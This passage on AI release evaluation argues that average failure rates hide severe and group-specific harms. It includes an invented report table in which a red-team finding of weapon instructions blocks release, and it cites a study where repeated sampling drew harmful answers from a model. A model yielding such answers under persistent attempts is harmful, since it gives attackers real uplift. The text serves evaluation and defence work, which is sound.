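A fair objection to frequency weighting is that it makes the worst problems look small. If a group makes up 1% of users and the model fails them 5% of the time and everyone else 0.01% of the time, the overall failure rate is only about 0.06%. That average doesn't show that people in the group face 500 times the risk of everyone else.

Harm from rare catastrophes is even harder to estimate, because multiplying a tiny exposure by an enormous consequence relies almost entirely on two guesses. Exposure can also change quickly when attackers are involved. If a red teamer finds a way to get usable instructions for a biological weapon, past logs may contain no examples of it, but attackers could be using it within a day of someone posting it online.

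The developer should therefore report severe failures, rates for different groups, and the worst cases separately from the overall rate. It should also let a severe red-team finding stop a release, however rare the situation seems to be. An invented report might look like this:

| Measure | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted failure rate | 0.02%, down from 0.03% for the previous model | Supports release |
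| Severe failures in ordinary use | None in 100,000 conversations | Supports release, but cannot rule out rare failures |
| Group with the highest failure rate | 0.4% among teenagers writing in Spanish | Fix before offering the model to them |
| Worst red-team finding | Usable weapon instructions in 3 of 10 long conversations | Blocks release |

The good results in the first two rows can't make up for the result in the last row. The release goes ahead only after the developer has fixed the problem and the red team has tried again.

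A rule like this needs limits. A determined tester can find some harmful answer from almost any model, so if any such answer could block a release, almost no model would be released. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful questions. It gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them in a single attempt, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts at each. The developer could require that the finding involves a severe harm, that a real attacker could put in the same effort, and that the answer helps someone do more than they could with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift experiments are designed to measure this extra help.

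A company could still define "severe" so narrowly that nothing qualifies, or judge an attack too difficult because a launch date is close. To guard against this, it should write the definitions before testing starts and have an outsider decide whether a finding meets them. Rates for small groups are harder to produce, because a developer that has removed account details may not know which users are teenagers. It can usually tell what language someone is writing in, but for age or illness it would need volunteers willing to share that information, or simulated users, which can at least indicate where problems might be.
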